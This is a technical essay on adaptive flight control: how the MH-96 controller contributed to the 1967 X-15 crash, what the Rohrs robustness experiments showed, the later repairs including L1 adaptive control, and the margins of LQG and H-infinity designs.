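| 2 min 44 s | The ground controller reports that the aircraft is at the top of its climb |
| 2 min 58 s | Adams begins using the manual thruster controls |
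| 3 min 46 s | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The tail surfaces begin to oscillate at their maximum rate |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

The adaptive gain probably mattered well before the final oscillation. Tail surfaces have little effect in thin air, so the X-15 also had small rocket thrusters. A high gain normally meant thin air, so the MH-96 used its average gain to decide when to switch the thrusters on. To save fuel, it armed them automatically when the gain rose to 90 per cent and disarmed them when the gain fell to 60 per cent. On this flight, electrical noise repeatedly pushed the gain down, and the automatic thrusters stayed off for most of the time outside the atmosphere.

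Adams had no indicator to show that this had happened. Thompson and Welsh add that the thrusters had just rearmed each time he was due to perform a specific manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded. If the thrusters had been working throughout, they would have resisted the later change of heading. The noise also disengaged the pitch and roll servos at one point, and Adams re-engaged them within about five seconds.

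The display made matters worse because its precision mode, which pilots used only occasionally, showed different information on the same instrument. Barshi and colleagues find that Adams's manual thruster inputs made sense if he was reading the display as though it were in normal mode. He turned the nose further from the direction of flight until, at about 240,000 feet, the aircraft was travelling sideways and began to spin.

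Ground controllers had seen noisy data and knew about the malfunction lights. Even so, 36 seconds before Adams reported the spin, one of them told him he was in "real good shape". Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board recommended a heading indicator for the control room and medical screening of future X-15 pilots for vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

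Adams held the controls against the spin. His input and the aircraft's own stability stopped the spin at about 120,000 feet. By then the aircraft was upside down in a steep dive, and whether it survived depended largely on the MH-96.

### Saturation and the missing gain reduction

Thompson and Welsh report that the gains in all three axes reached their maximum during the spin. The large commands and fast rotation had masked the oscillations that would normally have lowered the gains.

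This kind of masking happens when an electronic circuit saturates, or reaches its limit. Suppose an amplifier can output at most 10 volts, and its input calls for a steady 15 volts with a 2-volt ripple. The output stays at 10 volts, so the ripple does not reach the gain changer's filter. The gain changer detects no oscillation and raises the gain, as designed. NASA found that in the earlier incidents, saturation had driven the gain above its critical value in this way.

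During the dive, the gain had to fall quickly. Air at 60,000 feet is about 17 times as dense as at 120,000 feet, so at constant speed the tail becomes about 17 times as effective and the critical gain falls by the same factor. The X-15 made this descent in less than half a minute. According to Thompson and Welsh, commands from the pilot or from the system itself prevented the gain changer from reducing the pitch gain as it normally would have.

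The tail surfaces swept back and forth through 20 degrees at their limit of 26 degrees per second. Each sweep took 0.77 seconds and a full cycle about 1.5 seconds, so the surfaces completed roughly eleven cycles before the aircraft broke up. Meanwhile, they could not control roll or damp the aircraft's motion. Loads on the airframe rose to about 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways.

A surface at its rate limit also responds late. If the controller commands a smooth swing of 15 degrees in each direction at that frequency, the surface moves only 10. It reverses only when the command comes back past its position, which puts it about 48 degrees of phase behind. A reasonable phase margin usually allows for no more extra lag than this. The lag grows with the size of the command, so a loop that is stable for small movements can sustain a large oscillation.

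Thompson and Welsh blame both adaptation and the X-15's hardware. They say that faster servos, separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or a fully electric stick would have prevented this failure. The electric stick would have helped because the X-15's mechanical linkage let the pilot command more movement than the electronics could handle. They write that adaptation "cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises.

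This account is the best supported. It draws on gains and surface positions recorded during the flight, and the mechanism it describes had already appeared twice. It also comes from people with no obvious reason to favour either side, since they recommended adaptive control only where it offered clear advantages over a simpler system.

### A simulated crash and a modern replacement

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, researchers at MIT and Boeing, asked whether a newer adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They simulated the X-15 and the MH-96, and represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight.

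The simulated aircraft's heading began to drift, pausing at around 15 degrees near the top of the climb. The aircraft then left its planned path, began to roll rapidly and dived, and oscillations appeared in the signal controlling the gain. These events resemble the reported ones, but the model did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. Dydek and colleagues attribute the missing recovery to piloting techniques that their simulated controller lacked.

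Leaving out the recovery is a serious limitation, because the real pitch oscillation started after the spin had ended. The simulated aircraft went from the spin to the ground without passing through the state in which the real one broke up. According to the paper, the simulation may have become inaccurate soon after the dive began.

The assumed failure, in which a control surface loses most of its effect for the rest of the flight, is also doubtful. Thompson and Welsh instead describe electrical noise that lowered the gain and briefly disconnected two servos. In the timeline, the disturbance ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. Dydek and colleagues say that recorded flight data from the crash were unavailable and reconstruct the events from radio transcripts, but Thompson and Welsh had published a plot of those data.

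Dydek's MIT thesis, *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (2007), describes the model in more detail. The model limits how far the control surfaces can move, to 30 degrees either way, but not how fast. It also omits the notch filter, because the simulated airframe is rigid and has no structural vibration to suppress. The simulation shows that one assumed failure could lead to a crash with a similar path, but it cannot test whether rate limits and filter lag caused the real oscillation.

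The modern controller completed the flight with the same failure. It computes commands using a table of fixed gains for ten points along the planned trajectory, then adds an adaptive correction. The correction depends on the error between the aircraft and a reference model, minus the part the controller attributes to actuator saturation. Subtracting that part keeps the controller from changing its parameters to remove an error that no parameter setting could remove. Another term keeps the parameters from growing without limit.

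Those features address real weaknesses of the MH-96, which raised its gain when saturation hid the oscillation. But the new design also measures more of the aircraft's motion, accounts for coupling between pitch, roll and yaw, and adds adaptation to a carefully designed fixed controller. The thesis does not report how that fixed controller would perform alone in the crash scenario, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery came from adaptation.

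Dydek compares the adaptive and fixed versions at a single flight condition, Mach 2.6 at 60,000 feet. The adaptive version tolerated a much greater loss of control effectiveness. Dydek advises against high adaptation rates when there are time delays, because they reduce robustness. Since a rate-limited control surface also responds late, a controller that tolerates lost effectiveness may not handle the problem on the X-15.

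The thesis and the 2008 paper state that with modern controllers all of the programme's nearly 200 flights would have been safe, a claim that one simulated failure cannot support. A fuller version of the study, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), describes its controller as accommodating limits on actuator magnitude. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) later gave a guarantee for actuators with a strict speed limit, and notes that its authors' earlier work had let the control rate exceed the specified limit.

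### Does a gain that was already high count against adaptation?

NASA's later reviewers placed most of the blame on factors other than the adaptive controller, the MH-96. Barshi and colleagues name two causal factors. The programme's managers had not required tests of experimental equipment under flight conditions, and Adams was not warned, either by the aircraft's systems as designed or by the ground controllers, that he might have control problems and false data. They list the MH-96 as a contributing factor because of its known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain and because a failure in it could interfere with the pilot's control. A companion paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), similarly emphasises how electrical, control and instrument failures combined.

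Orr and Dennehy analysed the final oscillation in the *Journal of Aircraft* in 2017. They concluded that the dynamics of adaptation were not a causal factor, and blamed structural filters whose design had not allowed for actuators reaching their rate limit. This agrees with NASA's older account of the notch filter. The filter delayed the signal even when the control surfaces could keep up, and reaching the rate limit then added more delay.

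The example plant shows how this can happen without any change in gain. With b = 1, the same two lags of 0.1 seconds, and an actuator command that can change by at most 1 unit per second, any constant gain between 1 and 16.2 is stable for small movements. But if x swings far enough, the actuator falls behind and the swings grow. By the author's calculation, this takes a swing of about 0.9 units in each direction at k = 2, 0.22 at k = 4 and 0.09 at k = 6.

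Tripling the gain makes the loop about ten times easier to destabilize, and adaptation dynamics cannot be the cause because the gain stays constant in each case. The X-15 differed from this plant in important ways, so the figures illustrate only the mechanism. They show that the 2017 finding, even if entirely correct, rules out only the changes in gain during the oscillation as a cause. It does not establish that the oscillation would have started at a lower gain.

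On the actual aircraft, the MH-96 set the gain adaptively. It raised the gain to the maximum during the spin, which was appropriate for very thin air, but then failed to lower it in time. A fixed gain also has to be acceptable in dense air, so designers could not have chosen one that high. Thompson and Welsh treat lowering the gain manually as an option for Adams, but he had no indication that it was needed. Barshi and colleagues conclude that disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control would probably have prevented the oscillation. Adams was supposed to disengage it, and the evidence suggests that he forgot.

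In defense of adaptation, a fixed controller with the same high gain, filter and actuators could probably have oscillated too, so designers of any high-gain controller must consider rate limits. But a fixed controller could not have moved from a safe gain to an unsafe one during the flight unless it used gain scheduling. A schedule based on accurate air data would have lowered the gain as the aircraft descended, whatever the oscillation filter detected, but on this flight the electrical fault had also affected the flight-data computer.

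The final oscillation counts partly against adaptation, and so does the earlier thruster problem, which the debate over the oscillation tends to leave out. Noise changed the adaptive gain, and the changed gain switched off the thrusters, which made the drift into the spin more likely. Using the gain as a switch was a separate design choice, but it made a second system depend on an adapted parameter that did not reliably represent the state of the air.

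It is much harder to say whether Adams would have survived in a fixed-gain X-15. He would still have had false data, a heavy workload and little useful warning from the ground, so he might have entered the spin anyway. If he had then recovered from it in the same way, a modest fixed gain would probably have given him a better chance in the dive.

### Shorter versions of the story

Many accounts reduce the crash to one cause. The Aviationist's *That time an X-15 rocket plane entered hypersonic spin at Mach 5* (2017) says the adaptive system made the vehicle start oscillating as it fell into thicker air. This describes the last seconds reasonably well but omits the saturated actuators. Lecture slides on *L1 adaptive control* attribute the crash to an adaptive controller that was stable but not robust. Dydek and colleagues instead emphasise that the MH-96 had no proof of stability.

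Each of these technical explanations supports the kind of theory its authors were developing. The simulation study was well regarded by control engineers, and its 2010 version won the IEEE Control Systems Society's award for the outstanding paper in the society's magazine. Students who learn about the accident from this work may conclude that better adaptation theory would have been enough to prevent it.

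The opposite conclusion may also be biased. According to ACGSC's *X-15 lecture agenda*, Orr, the technical lead of NASA's 2014 review, is also a flight control specialist for the agency's Space Launch System rocket. That rocket's adaptive controller borrows ideas from the X-15's. Even so, NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* says that an electrical fault in an experiment started the accident and that the MH-96 control system contributed to it.

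## What did the Rohrs experiments show, and how was adaptive control repaired?

By 1980 theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, which nobody had done when the MH-96 first flew. In 1982 Charles Rohrs, a doctoral student at MIT, reported simulations in which controllers with such proofs became unstable on an ordinary plant. Control engineers argued about the result for years, and many safeguards in later adaptive controllers came out of that debate.

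### The stability theorems

The reasoning behind the theorems is easiest to follow on the engineer's model of the plant that Rohrs used:

dy/dt = −y + 2u.

The controller applies u = k₂r − k₁y, where r is the command. The reference model is dyₘ/dt = −3yₘ + 3r, and the plant would match it exactly with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 1.5. The controller starts from other values and adjusts them using the error e = y − yₘ:

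dk₁/dt = ye, dk₂/dt = −re.

Let p and q be the distances of k₁ and k₂ from their ideal values. The error then obeys de/dt = −3e + 2(qr − py). Now take V = e²/2 + p² + q², which combines the tracking error and the errors in the gains. In the derivative of V, every term containing p or q cancels, which leaves

dV/dt = −3e².

V never increases, so the error and both gains stay bounded. V also never falls below zero, so the accumulated e² is finite and the error converges to zero. This argument holds even if the gains never reach their ideal values.

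The theorems extended this reasoning to plants with any number of poles, the roots that govern a plant's natural motions. They required the plant's zeros, the values of s at which its transfer function vanishes, to be stable. Engineers also had to know the sign of the plant's gain, an upper limit on the number of poles, and the relative degree, which is the number of poles minus the number of zeros. The relative degree is roughly the number of lags between the command and the output.

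In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) called the assumption about relative degree very restrictive. The terms in the proof cancel because a gain error reaches e through a single lag, and a single lag never delays a sine wave by more than a quarter of a cycle. Real plants always have further lags at high frequencies, and these can add enough delay to prevent the cancellation.

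### What Rohrs simulated

The simulated plant had two poles that the engineer's model left out:

y = [2/(s + 1)] × [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] u.

The extra motions die out 15 times as fast as the modelled one and hardly oscillate. They would do no harm in a fixed design. The author calculates that any constant k₁ between −0.5 and 17.0 stabilises the full plant. The simulations started at k₁ = 0.65 and k₂ = 1.14. If those gains were held constant, the output would settle within 1 per cent of a constant command, and k₁ could rise to 26 times its starting value before the loop became unstable.

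With adaptation on, most of the runs diverged. The paper gives plots but not exact divergence times, so the last column shows each plot's time span.

| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Result | Time span (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable | 20 |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | Stable | 20 |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable | 72 |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable | 560 |
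| 0 | 3 (constant) | Unstable | 1,120 |

Rohrs and colleagues also tried a less damped plant, 100/(s² + 8s + 100), with a command of 2 and a disturbance of only 0.1 sin 8t. This run diverged about as quickly as the one with 0.5 sin 8t.

Rohrs and colleagues traced the failures to the way the adaptive law multiplies two signals and integrates the product. If the error and the measured output both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the product of the two waves usually has a non-zero average, so its integral grows for as long as the waves last. A bounded error can therefore push the gains up without limit. They called this an infinite-gain operator and found one in every adaptive algorithm they examined.

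The loop then becomes unstable in one of two ways. At 16.1 radians per second the plant delays a sine wave by half a cycle, so corrections at that frequency reinforce the error. The oscillation and the gains grow together, and the loop diverges quickly, even though the gains are still at values that would be stable if held constant. At other frequencies the output seems to settle while k₁ drifts slowly towards its limit.

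In the run with a constant disturbance, the controller appears to perform better and better until it fails. With a command of zero, the law for k₁ reduces to dk/dt = γx² from the earlier examples, and the measured output settles at 3/(1 + 2k₁). By the author's calculation, k₁ takes about 800 seconds to climb from 0.65 to 17. Over that time, the measured output shrinks from 1.3 to 0.09.

The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so a constant offset of 0.03 would take about three months to cause the same instability. This may help explain why some working controllers had shown no sign of the problem.

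### A verdict that softened

Rohrs (1982), in *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, concluded that engineers could not use any of the algorithms with confidence, because "instability will set in with a high probability". In an early version of the journal paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) said that the algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. They also thanked Petar Kokotovic and Bernie Cyr for finding errors in the first published simulations, which the team had since corrected.

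The final version, from 1985, was milder. It accepted adaptive control where engineers could guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable or adding other "safety nets". It also called for research into how the adaptive systems already in use differed from the ones in the theorems.

In a commentary printed directly after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Åström accepted the simulations but blamed poor excitation, since the command was constant while the controller was adjusting two parameters. On the Rohrs plant, a disturbance could therefore push the gains along the line k₂ = k₁ + 0.5, where the output still settles at the command. A sine-wave command would determine both gains if its frequency were low enough for the model to be accurate and its amplitude large enough to outweigh the disturbances. Åström's rule was "don't fit a model to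 bad data", so he advised engineers who cannot choose the command to monitor the excitation and, when it is poor, either add a probing signal or switch adaptation off.

Anderson's 2005 review reached a similar diagnosis and noted that the theorems' conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a plant that violates them need not fail. For example, the run with the command at 8 radians per second violated the condition on relative degree but stayed stable. In the other runs, the signals either carried too little information or carried it at frequencies where the model was wrong.

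The command at 16.1 radians per second did the latter. With constant gains, the real plant's output at that frequency can only move exactly in step with the command or opposite to it. The reference model's output lags the command by 79 degrees, so no pair of constant gains can make the plant match the model. The error never goes away, and the controller never stops adjusting the gains.

These replies explain the failures well, but the practical problem remains because engineers cannot choose their disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues had already conceded in 1985 that enough low-frequency excitation might help, and warned that it was no panacea. However, they had no evidence for their claim of a "high probability" of instability. Their runs show that ordinary signals can destabilise these algorithms, but estimating how often this happens would take a representative sample of plants and disturbances.

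### Dead zones and leakage

The simplest repair is to stop adapting when the error is small. With a dead zone of width x₀, the simple law becomes

dk/dt = γx² if |x| is greater than x₀, and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier drift example, noise with a mean square of 0.001 drove k from 5 to the limit of 16.2 in about three hours. A dead zone of 0.1, just over three times the typical size of that noise, stops the drift completely if the noise never exceeds 0.1. If the noise is normally distributed, occasional peaks exceed 0.1 and k still reaches the limit in about a week. The dead zone also makes the controller ignore real errors smaller than x₀, and the engineer needs to know the size of the disturbances in advance.

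Leakage, which engineers also call σ-modification, pulls the gain steadily back towards zero:

dk/dt = γx² − σk.

With γ = 1, σ = 0.0001 and a mean squared output of 0.001, k settles at 10, where the two terms balance. For the example plant with b = 1, that is well inside the stable range of 1 to 16.2. However, the balance point depends on the noise, and a 27 per cent rise in noise amplitude moves it to the upper limit.

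Quiet conditions cause the opposite problem. Without noise to keep it high, k falls from 10 to 1 in about 6.4 hours. Below 1, the output grows in another burst, which pushes k back up. If the leftover motion is a millionth of a unit, k falls to about 0.96 before the output is large enough to reverse the fall, and the output peaks at almost 0.05. These bursts recur about every 15 minutes and slowly shrink.

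Bursts of that size might be tolerable. Raising σ to 0.01 would let the controller withstand noise with ten times the amplitude, but would also make the bursts roughly ten times larger.

A variant called e-modification makes the leakage proportional to the error, so that it fades as the error does:

dk/dt = γx² − μ|x|k.

In *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, Nguyen notes that either kind of leakage can stabilise the Rohrs plant, but engineers must find the right amount by trial and error. He proposes a version for which the minimum leakage can be calculated. For the Rohrs plant, its law is dk₁/dt = γ(ye − νy²k₁), with a matching law for k₂, and the leakage coefficient ν must be at least 0.117.

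This repair makes tracking less accurate. When adaptation is very fast, ν = 0.117 gives no phase margin, and the output settles at 97 per cent of a constant command. Raising ν to 0.426 gives a phase margin of 45 degrees but lowers the output to 90 per cent of the command. At ν = 1, the margin is 78 degrees and the output settles at 80 per cent. In the limit of infinitely fast adaptation, Nguyen's controller becomes u = (2/ν)(yₘ − y), which is ordinary feedback with a constant gain.

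### Limits on the gain and on its speed

Projection keeps the parameters inside a set that the engineer chooses in advance. For a single gain with an upper limit K, the law is

dk/dt = γx² if k is less than K, and 0 once k reaches K.

Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues explain in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* why this helps the theory. The parameters stay bounded whatever the error does, so the rest of the loop behaves like a linear system with changing but limited coefficients. They use this to prove that all signals stay bounded from any starting state, even with some unmodelled dynamics. The proof requires measuring the plant's whole state, and the unmodelled dynamics must be weak or fast enough. Doubling the permitted feedback gain halves the unmodelled dynamics the proof allows. When the unmodelled dynamics are a time delay, their condition essentially requires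 a plant that is stable without control.

The engineer still has to choose K, and because noise can push k up to K, K must be a safe gain for every possible plant. In the example plant, K = 1.3 works if b lies between 1 and 10, but so does a fixed gain of 1.3. No K works if b lies between 1 and 20, just as no fixed gain did. For this law, projection therefore gives a guarantee only where a fixed gain could have given one. Projection is more useful alongside leakage, or in a law that can also lower the gain.

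Normalisation deals with large signals by dividing the update by a measure of their size:

dk/dt = γx²/(1 + x²).

Applying the same idea to the MIT rule means dividing the update by 1 + yₘ². With the earlier plant and g = 0.5, this change makes the adaptation loop stable for a constant command of any size, including the command of 3 that made it unstable before.

Normalisation also helps the example plant after a large upset. Suppose that x starts at 100 and k at 0, with γ = b = 1 and no lags. The original law drives k to 101, far beyond what the real plant with its lags could tolerate, while the normalised law stops at 4.2. The normalised law also reacts more slowly, so x climbs to 165 before falling, compared with barely above 100 under the original law. Normalisation does not reduce slow drift, because the divisor is almost 1 when x is small.

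### Probing and switching

Adding excitation changes the command, for example from r to r + A sin ωt, but not the adaptive law. According to Rohrs and colleagues, this was apparently the only way to counteract the drift that sinusoidal disturbances caused in their algorithms, and the excitation had to be strong enough to overwhelm the disturbance. The excitation can cause large unwanted movement. In their one stable run, the sine wave made the reference model's output swing 0.7 above and below its average of 0.3.

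Another approach restricts the system to controllers computed in advance and lets a supervisor choose among them. In multiple-model control, the supervisor compares several models of the plant with the measurements and selects the controller paired with the model that fits best. As the earlier pairs of plants showed, a good fit alone is not a safe basis for that choice.

Rosa, Shamma and colleagues, in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, avoid relying on a model for stability. Any adaptive law may propose a controller, and a separate supervisor checks how large the plant's signals become while that controller is running. The supervisor calculates a weighted measure N of signal size, in which older values count for less. At the end of each trial, the controller passes if

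N(now) ≤ γN(start of trial) + l,

where γ is less than 1 and l is an allowance for disturbances. A controller that fails comes off the list. If all of them fail, the supervisor restores the whole list, lengthens the trials and raises the allowance. If at least one controller on the list can stabilise the plant, only a finite number of failures can occur and the signals stay bounded.

Michael Athans, who co-wrote the Rohrs paper, also worked on this method, and the team tested it on the Rohrs plant with a command of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t. They divided each gain's range of −50 to 50 into steps of 2. The unsupervised loop diverged within 500 seconds. With the supervisor, two controllers failed their trials, and the loop then remained stable until the simulation ended at 2,000 seconds.

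The supervisor can reject a bad controller only after letting it run, and Rosa and colleagues warn that the resulting transients may be unacceptable in practice. In the example plant with the two-entry gain table, if b = 20 and the supervisor tries k = 1.9, which suits a weak plant, the oscillation grows about sixfold in a one-second trial and about 250-fold in a three-second trial. If trials are very short, however, the supervisor may reject a good controller before it has had time to work.

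### L1 adaptive control and the Rohrs flight test

Dead zones, leakage, projection and normalisation all limit how far or how fast the parameters move. L1 adaptive control, which Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao introduced in the 2000s, lets the estimate change as fast as the computer allows and instead limits what reaches the actuator. Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, describe a version with three parts. A predictor simulates the desired response and adds d̂, an estimate of everything that makes the real plant differ from it:

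dŷ/dt = −mŷ + m(u + d̂).

The estimate changes in proportion to the prediction error, within fixed bounds:

dd̂/dt = −Γ(ŷ − y).

The controller then sends out the command minus a smoothed version of d̂. A low-pass filter, which blocks fast variations, does the smoothing.

The developers' main claim is that L1 control separates adaptation from robustness. *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, a page on Hovakimyan's website, says that adaptation can be arbitrarily fast while the delay margin stays above a fixed positive value. In an ordinary model-reference controller, that margin shrinks towards zero as adaptation speeds up. In L1 control, the engineer sets the trade-off between performance and robustness through the filter. The method is named after the L1 norm, which appears in its stability condition and measures how much a system can amplify the peak of a signal.

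Dobrokhodov and colleagues, including Hovakimyan, Cao and Lena Valavani from the Rohrs team, tested the Rohrs problem in flight on a small unmanned aircraft. The adaptive controller adjusted the turn rate requested from a commercial autopilot. Software added unmodelled dynamics, so that the combined plant delayed a sine wave by half a cycle at 1.6 radians per second. The L1 controller had an adaptation gain Γ of 30,000 and a filter bandwidth of 0.6 radians per second. The team tuned it and a conventional adaptive controller to have similar delay margins.

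In flight, when the command oscillated at 1.6 radians per second, the conventional controller's parameters drifted and its output exceeded 100 degrees per second. With e-modification the parameters stayed bounded, but the aircraft did not follow even the constant part of the command. With L1 control the aircraft stayed stable and followed the constant part, but not the oscillation. It followed slower commands well, and its accuracy declined gradually as the frequency rose.

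This is good evidence that L1 control avoids the Rohrs instability, at least on this aircraft. It is weaker evidence that fast adaptation helps, because the filter removes much of the controller's correction at 1.6 radians per second. A simulated failure in the same work gives a more useful comparison with a fixed design. When the left aileron jammed at 6 degrees, the autopilot recovered in about 20 seconds without an adaptive controller and about 15 seconds with L1 control. The conventional adaptive controller also needed about 20 seconds, but became unstable when the aileron started working again.

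### Is L1 control really adaptive?

Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1–“Adaptive” Control*, argue that the method succeeds because it is a fixed controller in disguise. Their proof is short for a plant with one state,

dx/dt = −αx + u − θx,

where the engineer chooses α and does not know θ. An ordinary adaptive controller would set u to θ̂x, where θ̂ is the estimate of θ. The L1 controller passes that signal through a filter of bandwidth f, so that

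du/dt = −f(u − θ̂x).

The plant equation says that u − θx equals dx/dt + αx. Substituting this and integrating gives, apart from a constant,

u = −fx − fα∫x dt + f∫(θ̂ − θ)x dt.

The first two terms are a proportional-integral (PI) controller, a common fixed design that responds to the present error and its accumulated total. Its gains, f and fα, do not depend on the unknown θ, so an engineer could build it without adaptation. Adaptation contributes only through the last term. Ortega and Panteley prove that (θ̂ − θ)x goes to zero whenever the signals stay bounded, and that the L1 controller cannot stabilise the plant if the PI controller cannot.

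Faster adaptation is meant to make the last term decay faster, which brings the L1 controller closer to the fixed one. A very wide filter instead restores the ordinary adaptive controller. Ortega and Panteley add that the published stability condition for L1 control is far stricter than the PI controller's. Some transient guarantees also assume that the predictor starts in exactly the same state as the plant, which sensor errors make impossible in practice.

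Another critical analysis, *L1-Adaptive Control: Stability, Robustness, and Interpretations*, reports that adding the filter gives worse bounds on performance and stability margin than standard adaptive control. It also finds that very high adaptation gains can cause numerical instability and make the loop less robust to unmodelled dynamics. This contradicts the claim of separation, although the analysis covers only a simple plant with a fully measured state.

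The developers had already conceded part of the main criticism. In a 2011 paper that Ortega and Panteley quote, Hovakimyan and colleagues wrote that L1 controllers "approximate an implementable non-adaptive linear controller". Van Heusden, Talebian and Dumont (2015) ask why in the subtitle of *Analysis of L1 adaptive state feedback control*. The developers maintain that the L1 controller is still fundamentally different from the equivalent fixed controller, because only the fixed one has to invert the desired dynamics. In *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, they say that this difference makes L1 suitable for a wider class of nonlinear systems, and that fast adaptation can compensate for rapid changes in the plant.

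For a linear plant with constant unknown parameters and a fully measured state, the critics have the better case. If a fixed PI controller does the same job, the engineer can check its gain and phase margins before flight and leave out the estimator. The critics' proof does not cover nonlinear plants or parameters that change quickly, where the developers expect the greatest benefit. A direct test would be to fly the L1 controller and its equivalent fixed controller on the same aircraft with the same failures, but the Rohrs flight tests compared L1 control only with other adaptive controllers.

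## What does a fixed worst-case design guarantee, and how does it fail?

Engineers can calculate a fixed controller's stability margins before flight, but those margins may be tiny. In the 1970s, a popular method of designing controllers by optimisation was found to allow such small margins, and robust control theory developed partly in response.

### Optimal controllers with almost no margin

The popular method was LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian), which combines two calculations. The first finds the gains that minimise an average cost made up of squared deviations and squared commands. The second, a Kalman filter, uses a model of the plant to estimate quantities the sensors do not measure directly. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, explain that LQG was popular because it automated design, handled several inputs and outputs at once and suited aerospace work, where good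 models were often available. They add that the first calculation alone gives generous margins if the controller can measure everything it needs. The loop then stays stable if its gain falls by almost half or rises by any factor, and it has a phase margin of 60 degrees.

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, examined what margins remain once the Kalman filter is in the loop. The abstract reads, in full, "There are none." Doyle, who worked for Honeywell, proved this with a small unstable plant:

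dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + v.

Here w is noise that disturbs the plant and v is noise in the measurement y. The designer chooses q, the penalty on deviations relative to commands, and σ, the assumed strength of w relative to v. The optimal controller gain is then f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the real actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes, the loop can be stable only if

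1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0.

With q and σ both equal to 60, d and f are both 10. The loop is then unstable if the actuator is more than 1 per cent stronger than expected, or more than 8 per cent weaker. With q and σ both equal to 9,600, an actuator 0.01 per cent too strong is enough to make the loop unstable.

This weakness comes from the filter, which uses the model to predict the effect of every command. If the actuator is stronger than the model assumes, the filter's estimate is wrong, and the controller applies a high gain to it. Doyle noted that engineers had often raised q or σ because they believed this made a loop less sensitive to errors. Many LQG controllers have good margins, but the method does not guarantee them, so the engineer has to check each design.

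### The small-gain condition

Robust design makes the model's possible error part of the problem. A common description of the plant is

P(s) = P₀(s)[1 + W(s)Δ(s)].

P₀ is the engineer's model. W is a stable transfer function, and |W(jω)| is the largest relative error the engineer allows for at frequency ω. Δ is the unknown part, which can be any stable transfer function with |Δ(jω)| ≤ 1 at every frequency. Each choice of Δ gives one plant, and the controller has to handle all of these plants.

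Let K be the controller and let

T = P₀K/(1 + P₀K),

which describes how the model's output responds to a command when the loop is closed. Suppose that K stabilises P₀. Then K stabilises every plant in the set if and only if

|W(jω)T(jω)| < 1 at every frequency ω.

This is the small-gain condition. A signal that leaves Δ travels round the rest of the loop and comes back multiplied by −WT. If the magnitude of that factor is below 1 at every frequency, the signal shrinks on every trip and dies out. If it reaches 1 at some frequency, the set contains a Δ with the phase needed to return the signal at full strength, and the oscillation never dies out.

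For the example plant with k = 1.3, the model is b/(s − 1) and W is the relative error from leaving out the two lags of 0.1 seconds. That error is 20 per cent at 1 radian per second and 112 per cent at 10. The largest value of |WT| is 0.25 when b = 1 and 0.95 when b = 10, and the controller passes for every b from 1 to 10. This guarantees stability with any stable omitted dynamics whose relative error is no larger than that of the two lags at every frequency, so the engineer needs to know only how large that error could be at each frequency.

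The guarantee covers only stability. It assumes a linear loop, so it does not hold if an actuator reaches its limit or runs out of hydraulic fluid. In this example, it also assumes that b stays constant, although b may have any value from 1 to 10.

The small-gain condition can also reject a controller that would work. Suppose the engineer includes the lags in the model, sets b to 5.5 and treats the range from 1 to 10 as an error of 82 per cent either way. The largest value of |WT| is then about 2.2, so k = 1.3 fails the condition, although the Routh test shows that it stabilises the plant for every b in the range. A wrong value of b only scales the response, but the condition also allows for errors that shift its timing, and so for plants that cannot occur.

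H-infinity design uses this test to find the controller. The H-infinity norm of a stable transfer function is its largest gain at any frequency. Besides W, the engineer chooses a weight W₁ that is large at frequencies where disturbances must be small. Let S = 1/(1 + P₀K), the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance in the output. An algorithm then searches for the stabilising K that minimises the peak of √(|W₁S|² + |WT|²) over all frequencies. A peak below 1 ensures that the model meets the disturbance target and that K stabilises every plant in the set. A peak below about 0.71 ensures that every plant in the set also meets the target. LQG minimises an average cost, so it can leave the loop fragile over a narrow range of frequencies. H-infinity design minimises the peak at the worst frequency, but its result still depends on how well the engineer chose W.

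### The cost of covering every case

A controller designed for a whole set of plants usually performs worse on most of them than a controller designed for each one. With k = 1.3, the example plant is sluggish at b = 1 and within a factor of 1.25 of instability at b = 10. At both ends, a deviation takes about 2.5 seconds to shrink to 37 per cent of its size. An engineer who knew b could cut that to 0.5 seconds by setting k = 4/b. The fixed controller is that fast only when b is near 3.

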